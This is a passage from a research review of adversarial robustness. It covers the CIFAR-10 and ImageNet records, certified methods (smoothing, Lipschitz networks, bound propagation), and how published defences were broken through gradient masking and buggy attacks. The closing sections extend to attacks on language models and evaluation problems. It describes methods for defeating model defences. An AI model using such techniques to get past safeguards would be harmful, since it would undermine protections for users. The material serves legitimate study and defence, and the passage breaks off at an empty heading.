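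Such images are a side effect of robustness. An attack can fool an ordinary network just by adding faint noise that people ignore. A robust network depends more on shapes and textures that people also use, so the attack has to alter those. In images as small as CIFAR-10's, changes within the usual budget can blur an animal's outline or suggest another animal's face.

Some evidence of this comes from outside the study. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that saw images altered within the same 8/255 limit and agreed with the attacker's label. The audience chose from a short list of classes, which would have made agreement more likely.

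If these findings hold, 100% is the wrong target, because to reach it a network would have to answer "horse" for a picture in which people see a dog. The usual limit on changes to an image was supposed to rule out such pictures. Even with a lower target, the network remains well behind people. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises its score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

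Prach and Lampert take human vision as proof that an accurate and robust classifier can exist. This can be consistent with the human study because they mostly use a much smaller budget, an ℓ2 length of 36/255, or about 0.14. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, twelve times as much. People could easily be robust to the smaller change but not the larger one.

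### How far to trust the ceiling

The agreement between the predicted 89.8% and the human 90.46% is weaker evidence than it looks. The human figure is an upper estimate because it assumes perfect answers on the images that nobody checked. It also comes from attacks designed to fool a network, and ones designed to fool people might lower it. For the prediction, Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula, in which poor image quality limits the benefit of adding more images. With perfect images, this formula gives a loss of 0.52, which converts to a ceiling of about 87%.

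A ceiling also appears only in formulas that include a constant like E. The authors fitted a plain power law as well, with no such constant, to the lowest loss at each level of computing. The three fits give different predictions for 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76:

| Formula | Predicted loss | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain power law, no ceiling | 0.50 | 88% |
| Main formula | 0.61 | 80% |
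| Formula with a limit from image quality | 0.63 | 79% |

At the speed assumed above, 10²⁵ operations would take 25,000 chips about 11 days. The choice of formula determines whether 88% is attainable with that much compute or not attainable at all with such images. Including a constant in the formula is reasonable because some attacked images are unrecognisable, but its exact value is uncertain.

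The estimate is also doubtful because it extrapolates so far. The largest run in the main fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so 10³⁰ is more than nine orders of magnitude further out, while the fit covers only about three. Its predictions did match the results well for two sets of images left out of the fit, one of which, with an FID of 14.26, was much poorer than any the fit had used. But the ceiling near 90% depends on extrapolating to images better than any in the study.

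All of these runs also used much the same recipe of a WideResNet, the TRADES loss, ten attack steps and images from similar generators. A better recipe could change the compute needed for each point and perhaps the ceiling too. In a small example of this, Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute as an earlier record network that scored 70.69%, but trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and reached 71.59%. The fit does not cover transformers, which held the ImageNet record by 2022, or any dataset other than CIFAR-10.

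Work from 2025 and 2026 has not contradicted the prediction, but little of it tests the prediction directly. Zimmerli and colleagues found that robustness across 36 ImageNet networks grew with the logarithm of data and network size. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by about three percentage points. However, their attacks included coloured masks and changes of artistic style, with no limit on how much the image could change. In text, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the computing needed to push the success rate of attacks on spam classifiers below 10% grew more slowly than the size of the classifier. The need for so much computing may therefore be specific to images, or to this kind of attack.

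*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) examined the computing a model uses while answering, which neither scaling law includes. The team, which included Bartoldson, still considered CIFAR-10 robustness unsolved. They tested models that take both images and text, adding an instruction to ignore misleading text in a picture. They measured robustness by the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is harder to fool. After 300 attack steps, the loss for a model with extensive adversarial training was 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it. The instruction gave no protection to a model without such training, so extra computing at this stage seems to add to adversarial training rather than replace it.

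### Why a ceiling does not explain the lack of new records

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the 2024 network first on CIFAR-10. A ceiling cannot explain why nothing has replaced it, because even the lower prediction of 84% is ten points above the record, and the formula behind it also predicts further gains.

Ten times the computing used for the record should raise accuracy to about 76%. This would take about four days on 100 chips at the speed Bartoldson and colleagues assumed, plus the cost of generating about two billion more images. That is a lot for a university group to spend on a gain of two or three percentage points, especially with the same method as before. A large company could easily afford it, so the lack of a new record since 2024 is probably due more to limited interest than to technical limits.

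## Did certified robustness stall too?

Certified robustness stalled on one of its main tests and kept improving on most of the others. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 has risen by less than 1.5 percentage points since 2022. Certified accuracy was still rising in 2025 and 2026 for small ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10 and for ℓ2 changes of every usual size on ImageNet. Researchers get these results mainly with randomised smoothing, Lipschitz-bounded networks and bound propagation, and each method suits a different kind of change.

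### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing gives any classifier a provable ℓ2 radius, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its standard form in 2019. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise masks a small deliberate change because noisy copies of the original and attacked images look much alike.

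Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The radius is

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 5% into −1.64. Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 5% "dog". The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or 0.73.

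The formula follows from a limit on how fast the votes can shift. Brau and colleagues explain that moving the image a distance d changes each Φ⁻¹ value by at most d/σ, whatever the classifier. An attacker can therefore do no better than lower the value for "cat" by d/σ and raise the value for "dog" by the same amount. The two values meet when 2d/σ equals the original gap between them, and solving for d gives R.

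Researchers can't calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower bound. They often also assume that all the other votes go to a single rival, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA), or 0.64 in the example. Because the estimate comes from a sample, the proof is probabilistic, and at the usual setting each image has up to a 0.1% chance of getting a radius that is too large.

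Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, this shows with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 99.93%, so the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ. Larger samples raise this limit but take more computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per photograph.

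### Smoothing on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Cohen's group trained classifiers on noisy images so that they could handle the noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead removed the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures step by step. Their method finds the diffusion step that corresponds to noise of size σ, uses the model to estimate the clean image in a single pass, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither model needs further training. Running all the remaining steps, as a generator normally would, made the classifier less accurate. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each extra step adds fresh noise, which destroys some information about the original picture.

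The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The "best other method" column shows the highest score at each radius among the methods that came after Cohen's and before diffusion denoising.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen's method, 2019 | Best other method by 2022 | Diffusion denoising, 2022 | Denoising with a retrained classifier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 64% |
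| 1.5 | 29.0% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19.0% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12.0% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 29% |

Diffusion denoising raised the best score at radius 0.5 by 14 points but did badly at radius 3. A large radius requires strong noise and nearly unanimous labels across noisy copies of an image. With a σ of 1, the highest that Carlini and colleagues used, radius 3 requires the same label on at least 99.87% of copies. When a photograph is very noisy, the denoiser has to fill in much of its content, and some of what it fills in misleads the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a remedy that searches for noise that leads to especially misleading denoised images and retrains the classifier on those images.

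The 2025 scores come from only 100 photographs, so each has a standard error of four to five points. The three-point gain at radius 0.5 could easily be chance. The 18-point gain at radius 1.5 is too large for that, but the new training does not account for all of it, because diffusion denoising with a classifier retrained on randomly chosen denoised images already reached 49% at that radius in the same comparison.

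Certified accuracy also rose in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025), which trained one network to both denoise and classify images. The network improved on earlier diffusion methods on ImageNet by an average of 5.3%, and by up to 11.6% at the larger radii, while needing about one eighty-fifth of the computing to classify an image. Its certified accuracy was still rising at the largest network size and training budget tested.

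On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy from smoothing rose quickly in 2019 and slowly afterward, more like the tested record. At radius 0.5, it rose from 43.0% to 63.4% within 2019, when Salman and colleagues combined smoothing with adversarial training and extra images. Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5% in 2022. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, passed 70% by using a diffusion model itself as the classifier, without additional data. At radius 1, certified accuracy rose from 22.0% to 39.6% within 2019 and reached 46.6% in 2025.

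Some of the latest work aims mainly to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a mathematical approximation of how noise passes through the network. This makes certification nearly ten times faster and gives higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. *RRISE* estimates the radius with a separate model instead of classifying thousands of noisy copies of every new image.

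### How Lipschitz-bounded networks work

A Lipschitz-bounded network has a known limit, L, on how much it can amplify a change. If the image moves an ℓ2 distance d, the network's class scores move a distance of at most L·d. A single run of the network is therefore enough to prove a distance within which no change to the image can alter the predicted class. The proof needs no sampling and mathematically has no chance of error.

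Suppose the network gives its highest score to "horse" and its second highest to "dog". The difference between them is the margin, M. To change the answer, an attacker has to lower the horse score by some amount a and raise the dog score by some amount b until a + b equals M. The limit on the scores requires

√(a² + b²) ≤ L·d

For a given d, the sum a + b is largest when the attacker splits the change equally, so that a and b are both L·d/√2. Their sum is then √2·L·d. The answer cannot change while this is smaller than M, so the provable radius is

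R = M / (√2·L)

The usual ℓ2 budget for these networks on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141. With L equal to 1, an image needs a margin of at least √2 × 0.141, or 0.20, to be certified at that budget. If the horse score is 0.75 and the dog score is 0.50, the margin is 0.25 and the radius is 0.177, so the image is certified at 36/255. It is not certified at 108/255, or about 0.424, which requires a margin of 0.60.

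A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness when the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L equal to 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance.

Multiplying the limits of all a network's layers gives a valid value of L. For an ordinary network, this product is usually so large that the radius is close to zero. Designers therefore build layers with a limit of 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The product is then also 1, and it is fairly close to the network's true limit because the layers don't shrink distances either.

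### LipNeXt and the effect of size

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to train much larger networks of this kind. Many earlier designs stored ordinary weights and converted them into an orthogonal matrix at every training step, which took a lot of computation. LipNeXt starts with an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step, which keeps it orthogonal. Because the rotation is small, a few terms of a series are enough to calculate it, and a correction after each pass through the training data removes the accumulated error.

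LipNeXt also avoids convolution, the operation that image networks normally use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues treated opposite edges of the picture as joined and proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it simply shifts the picture, with or without reversing the sign of every pixel value. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its internal signals by one position up, down, left or right, and mixes the signals using the orthogonal matrices.

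The table lists Lipschitz-bounded networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 images only.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley Large | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| 2022 | AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| 2023 | SLL X-Large | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
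| 2025 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, 64 million weights | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

At 36/255, the best score rose by 11.8 points in five years, with more than half of the gain after 2023. At 108/255, AOL has led since 2022, and the score on the original images can fairly be said to have stalled, partly because of what designers were trying to improve. AOL's training favours large margins, which helps at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, while the later networks do better on unaltered images and at small radii.

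Making networks larger also stopped helping on its own at the larger radii. The bigger LipNeXt network has higher certified accuracy than the smaller one at 36/255 but lower at 108/255, and still larger versions trained on the original images had lower certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a network fits its training images too closely to do well on new ones.

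Generated data largely solved the problem. Adding it raised the 256-million-weight network from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. A version with 512 million weights reached 81.7% and 55.8%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) had set a record of 69.05% at 36/255 with generated images, so the score with such data rose by more than 12 points in under three years.

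On ImageNet, LiResNet reached 14.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and 18.8% accuracy on unaltered images. A LipNeXt network with two billion weights reached 22.4% and 41.0%. In a separate experiment on 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues quadrupled the width of a 32-layer network, which gave it about 16 times as many weights and raised its certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

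The gain on ImageNet was smaller at 36/255, where LipNeXt reached 41.2%. That was 3.6 points above BRONet trained without generated data, but only half a point above BRONet trained with it. BRONet had 86 million weights, less than a twentieth as many as LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues did not train their LipNeXt networks for ImageNet on generated images, so LipNeXt may have room to improve.

Even the largest LipNeXt network is far behind smoothing at radius 1, where smoothing with a diffusion denoiser had already reached 54.3% certified accuracy in 2022. Smoothing's lead depends partly on classifiers trained on much larger image collections, and its proofs have a small chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance is too high for security-critical uses, and that sampling takes so much computation that most smoothing evaluations have used 1,000 images or fewer.

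Lipschitz proofs can also fail in practice if software miscalculates L. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable errors in the code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. A common method of calculating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the radius too large. LipNeXt avoids that calculation but trains with low-precision arithmetic, so its guarantee depends on rounding errors staying small.

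### How bound propagation works

Bound propagation is the main way to prove robustness to ℓ∞ changes in ordinary networks. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take under attack, then works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that must contain each internal value. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer.

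The simplest version, interval bound propagation, describes each range by its centre μ and its half-width r. A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b gives

μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the same set of weights with the minus signs removed. Activation functions are easier, because the common ones never decrease. Applying the function to both ends of a range gives the new range.

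These ranges always include every possible value, but they become too wide. Suppose two colour values, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A layer computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU, the most common activation function, turns any negative value into 0, so the range of the difference shrinks to between 0 and 0.2. The next layer adds the two results to get the score for "dog".

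Interval arithmetic puts the dog score between 0.8 and 1.4. The true maximum is 1.2, because the score is 2x₁ when x₁ is the larger value and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. If the score for "horse" stays at 1.3, no permitted change can make the network answer "dog". Interval arithmetic cannot prove this because it assumes the sum and the difference can reach their maximums independently, and further layers add to the error.

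More precise verifiers keep track of how the signals depend on one another. They can also split the problem into two cases for an uncertain ReLU, one where it passes its input on and one where it outputs 0. The number of cases can double with each one, so a complete check may take too long to be practical. Researchers therefore train networks to be easier to verify, by adding the interval bounds to the training loss. Tighter bounds usually give worse results when used in training, apparently because they make the loss harder to minimise.

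### The ℓ∞ record on CIFAR-10

The small network on RobustBench with a proved score of 32.24% at ℓ∞ 8/255 dates from 2019. Seven years later, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, reached 35.84% with AD-CERT, which is 3.6 points higher and the best result so far for an ordinary ReLU network.

Even this overstates the progress in methods. Other researchers got 35.28% by retraining networks with plain interval bounds, a method from 2018, and tuning the settings carefully.

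| Method | Year of method | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, retuned | 2018 | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 2023 | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 2024 | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 2026 | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 53.69% | 35.84% |

AD-CERT certifies 56 more of the 10,000 test images than the 2018 method does. The newer methods mostly improved clean accuracy, by about five points.

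AD-CERT trains two networks of the same design. The teacher gets ordinary adversarial training. The student learns to give the same answers on attacked images that the teacher gives on the originals, and its loss also includes the interval bounds. The teacher scored 41.99% under AutoAttack, but a leading verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The student scored 36.69% under AutoAttack, and the verifier proved robustness for 35.84% of images.

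The student's tested and proved scores are less than a point apart, so a better verifier would hardly raise the proved score. The hard part is training a network that is more robust and still provable. At 8/255, making the network provable lowered tested accuracy by about five points and clean accuracy by 20 points.

A different kind of network has the highest score. SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network designed for the ℓ∞ norm, reached 40.39% in 2022. In 2023, Altstidl and colleagues raised this to 41.78% by adding ten million generated images to its training data. One million had given 41.76%, so more of the same data is unlikely to help much. They did not try larger versions of SortNet because the computation it needs grows with the square of its width. In 2026, Melis and colleagues still list the original SortNet as the best overall at this budget.

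This is the clearest stall in certified robustness, but it doesn't extend to every ℓ∞ test. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget of 2/255, certified accuracy is 55.99% with retuned interval bounds, 63.61% with SABR and 65.08% with AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, certified accuracy at 1/255 rose from 20.96% with SABR to 27.73% with MTL-IBP and 28.19% with AD-CERT. The best scores on both datasets have risen by less than a point since 2024, but that is too short a time to call a stall. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, scores at the smaller of the two usual budgets are above 98%, leaving little room for improvement.

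### Comparing proved and tested scores

LipNeXt's score of 81.7% is higher than the tested CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%, but the two scores are for very different attacks. LipNeXt's proof covers changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.14. The tested record allows all 3,072 colour values to change by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

If every colour value changes by the same amount, a proof at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers the change only up to about 0.65 of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. But the proof also covers some changes that the ℓ∞ budget rules out, such as moving a single colour value by 36 steps, so neither budget contains the other.

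The difference is also large on ImageNet, where an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 to a 224 by 224 pixel photograph can have an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. LipNeXt's score of 22.4% is for an ℓ2 radius of 1. This difference is also why smoothing contributes so little to the ℓ∞ records. A smoothed classifier would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but its certified accuracy is already below 50% at a radius of 1.

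The table compares tested and proved scores on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. It gives the best of each from 2019 and the best since. For ℓ2, the later tested score comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), and the proved scores come from smoothing.

| Budget | Tested, 2019 | Proved, 2019 | Tested, latest | Proved, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
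| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 59.53% | 32.24% | 73.71% (2024) | 41.78% (2023) |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 69.24% | 63.4% | about 85% (2023) | over 70% (2024) |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between tested and proved accuracy grew from 27 to 32 points for the ℓ∞ budget and from about six to almost 15 for the ℓ2 budget. By these measurements, proved robustness gained less than tested robustness, even though gains in tested robustness were slowing. Tested scores are only upper bounds, so the true gap could be smaller.

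## Why did the field come to be seen as stuck?

Robustness research came to be seen as stuck because many new defences failed once other researchers attacked them carefully, and the best working defences were improving slowly. Researchers were already complaining about failed defences in 2018, when the CIFAR-10 record was still rising quickly. The complaint about slow improvement came later. Much of the criticism came from Nicholas Carlini and a few regular co-authors, who had broken many of the defences themselves.

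### Broken defences, 2018 to 2020

Thirteen papers at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, dealt with defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine that claimed, but did not prove, that their defences could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine defences depended on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the other, a defence for handwritten digits, which kept 55% accuracy. The remaining two papers used adversarial training, and their reported scores held up.

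Researchers then began to test their defences more seriously. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack on their own method rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. The team then chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. The researchers who had proposed 12 of them confirmed that the attacks worked.

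Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so breaking 13 out of 13 is not an estimate of how many published defences fail. But the attacks needed no new techniques. The hard part was working out which existing ones suited each defence. One defence, a set of adversarially trained detectors, had such a careful evaluation that the team expected it to survive. Its inventors had tested it with an attack that tried to raise the score of a wrong class, but the attack could do so by raising every class's score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. A better attack took each wrong class in turn, tried to push its score above all the others, and cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

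Several defences added a component to adversarial training and appeared to improve on it. The table gives four examples on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The first comes from the 2018 study and the other three from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Component added to adversarial training | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% |
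| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% |
| Set of detectors | 55% | 37% |

All four defenses turned out to be less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the component each one added also weakened the attack used during training, so the network didn't learn to resist strong attacks.

### How gradient masking works

The recurring fault was gradient masking, in which a network still has adversarial examples but its gradients no longer lead to them. This is also the likely reason MeanSparse scored too high under AutoAttack.

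PGD tries to increase the loss, which is higher when the network's answer is worse, using only the slope at its current position. Suppose the attacker can change a single colour value from 120 to anything between 112 and 128. The network answers "cat" below 126 and "dog" from 126 upwards, and the loss rises steadily with the value. The slope at 120 is positive, so the attack increases the value and soon reaches 126.

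Now suppose a defence rounds the value to the nearest ten before passing it to the network. Everything from 116 to 124 becomes 120. The landscape is now a staircase, and the attack starts in the middle of a flat step. The slope there is zero, so the attack doesn't move and the defence appears to work. But 126 becomes 130, which the network still labels "dog", so the adversarial example remains. An attacker who ignores the rounding when calculating the slope will find it.

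Thermometer encoding created steps of this kind by turning each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, such as 1111110000 for 0.66. Another defence from ICLR 2018 resized and padded each picture at random, so a slope calculated on one run could be wrong for the next. Its inventors had called an attack that accounted for many random choices "computationally impossible". But an attack that averaged the slope over random choices, as Athalye had done for the rotated guacamole picture, lowered the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

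k-Winners-Take-All made the landscape jagged. It keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can alter which signals remain. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss jumped from one plateau to another within changes of 0.1%. The slope at any one point was therefore a poor guide to the wider landscape. They averaged it over 20,000 random shifts of the picture, which smoothed out the jumps and gave the attack a direction to follow.

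Gradient masking often leaves warning signs in a paper's own results. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one step, and an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always succeed. Direct access to the network should help the attacker. But with the thermometer encoding defense, images made to fool a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the inventors' direct attack lowered it only to 80%.

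### Carlini's assessment in 2020

Carlini (2020) gave his own view of the 13 broken defences in an essay that February, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* He had expected to answer "undeniably", but his findings were more mixed. Ten of the 13 papers had tried an adaptive attack, which he considered a big improvement, yet the defences failed in the same ways as those of 2018. It worried him most that the papers argued at length that their results did not come from gradient masking, when they did.

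Carlini suggested several reasons why conferences kept accepting broken defences. Testing a defence properly is hard, especially for people who come from machine learning and are not used to thinking like an attacker. Each of the three conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defence papers, and too few reviewers knew how to check them. Inventors also had little reason to attack their own work thoroughly. Someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has a negative result, which is hard to publish. Carlini did not think anyone set out to do a bad evaluation, but good ones take time and nobody required them.

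He also thought reviewers expected too much. They seemed to accept a defence only if it claimed high accuracy against every kind of attacker, and he considered practically all such claims wrong. They rejected good papers with narrower aims. He wanted researchers to make small improvements and test them well.

Carlini still supported the research in his essay, writing "I believe in this research direction" and calling robust machine learning important. He left the question in his title unanswered. He saw progress in people now trying to attack their own defences, but said that in almost all cases they still did it incorrectly. Tramèr and colleagues were more hopeful at the end of their paper, calling the progress in testing encouraging.

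### The "crisis" of 2022

Two years later, Carlini was blunter in his slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. He contrasted robustness with image generation, which had improved so much since 2014 that a model could now draw a corgi in sunglasses riding a bicycle through Times Square. He also compared it with encryption, where AES, a standard cipher, had become "basically perfect" in less than six years. After more than six years of work on robustness, researchers were still publishing defences "that are broken by undergrads".

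The comparison with encryption is somewhat unfair because a cipher's designers can choose every operation in it, while a classifier has to learn from examples what a cat looks like.

Carlini wrote "Obviously not" in his slides in answer to whether the field had made zero progress. Researchers had become very good at testing defences when they tried hard. The result that surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet, where a diffusion model was about to raise the best scores at small radii. He asked for more attacks and defences on practical systems, where he thought the field still had a chance.

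### The workshop talk of 2024

In July 2024, Carlini gave the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* at the *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024), an AI safety meeting with 129 participants (Tan, 2024, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*). He presented his field as a cautionary tale, saying that researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. The number of papers is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because research on adversarial examples includes attacks, theory and other work that was never meant to raise robustness scores.

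He then ran the code of a defence published that year at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference. The network classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attack that came with the code raised accuracy to 100% on the images he tested. An attack should not make a network more accurate, so Carlini changed one character to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

The talk did not name the defence, but the details match SABRE, the subject of Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. SABRE cleans up an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its inventors reported that attacks within the usual CIFAR-10 budget succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. Carlini broke four successive versions of the code:

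- The first version replaced a usable gradient with a poor approximation during the attack. Removing the approximation lowered accuracy to 0%.
- The second version added rounding, with an artificial slope that was supposed to help the attack. The slope pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, as if each step of the staircase tilted downwards while the staircase as a whole went up. On a CIFAR-10 network that Carlini trained himself, correcting this lowered accuracy to 0%.
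- The third version rounded with no slope at all and appeared to reach 90%. Ignoring the rounding during the attack lowered accuracy to 0%.
- The fourth version had no rounding, but its gradients still pointed the wrong way, for reasons Carlini did not establish. Adding a minus sign lowered accuracy to 4%.

The original paper contained clear warning signs, such as a reported accuracy of 92.66% even against attacks allowed to change an image enough to turn any picture grey. The AI model GPT-4 identified the problem when Carlini gave it a published checklist for testing defences and a screenshot of the relevant part of the paper. Reviewers at a leading conference had accepted the paper, much as Carlini had feared in 2020.

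Carlini expected some of the audience to object that he had picked an easy target, so he also showed a plot of the field's best results, the record accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. On a log-odds scale, the records up to 2020 rose in roughly a straight line, and he said that someone extending it would have expected about 90% by 2024. Extending the leaderboard's 2017 to 2019 rate gives a similar figure, about 87%. The actual record in 2024 was 73.71%.

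Carlini told the audience, "We plateaued," although the record had kept rising slowly. He suggested that the problem might be too hard, because the attacker is allowed to know everything about the network and change any pixel. He advised them to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

### Are the newer problems harder?

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) extended the criticism to language models. The paper called robustness to small norm-bounded changes a "toy" problem that remained largely unsolved after a decade, and argued that the newer problems were harder to define, solve and evaluate.

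An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label. A budget limits how much the attacker can change the image, and gradients can be used to search automatically for the worst case. A language model writes free text, so people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. There is no natural limit on what a user may type, and gradients help less with choosing words than with adjusting colours. Skilled people still find worse failures than automatic searches do. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which can make a result impossible to repeat.

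Machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget something, has become harder to define and evaluate. It originally meant removing the influence of one training example, and researchers could compare the result with a model trained without that example. For a language model, the aim may be to remove the content of the Harry Potter books. But the model can also learn the story from reviews and fan discussions, so nobody can say exactly which examples to remove. Training another large model without them for comparison would also cost too much.

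In the workshop talk, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

The ICML 2026 version of the paper has a sharper title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, but the abstract hardly changed. The 2025 warning that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress" became a warning that it "may be failing" to do so. The new title is a stronger claim than the abstract, which still describes progress on the older problems as slow.

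In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions but put more of the blame on how researchers worked. They attribute the lack of progress largely to a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers without rigorous testing. Teams produced improvised defences that scored well but later failed, which left little for others to build on. They report that adaptive attacks had bypassed more than 50 defences published at top machine-learning venues. In many cases, standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out were enough.

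They recommend working on smaller problems with clear measures of success, using models that anyone can download. Although they criticise benchmark-chasing, they also want more public leaderboards, because many of the misleading scores came from tests that inventors had set up for their own defences. A shared leaderboard stops inventors from choosing their own tests.

### Replies to the charge of no progress

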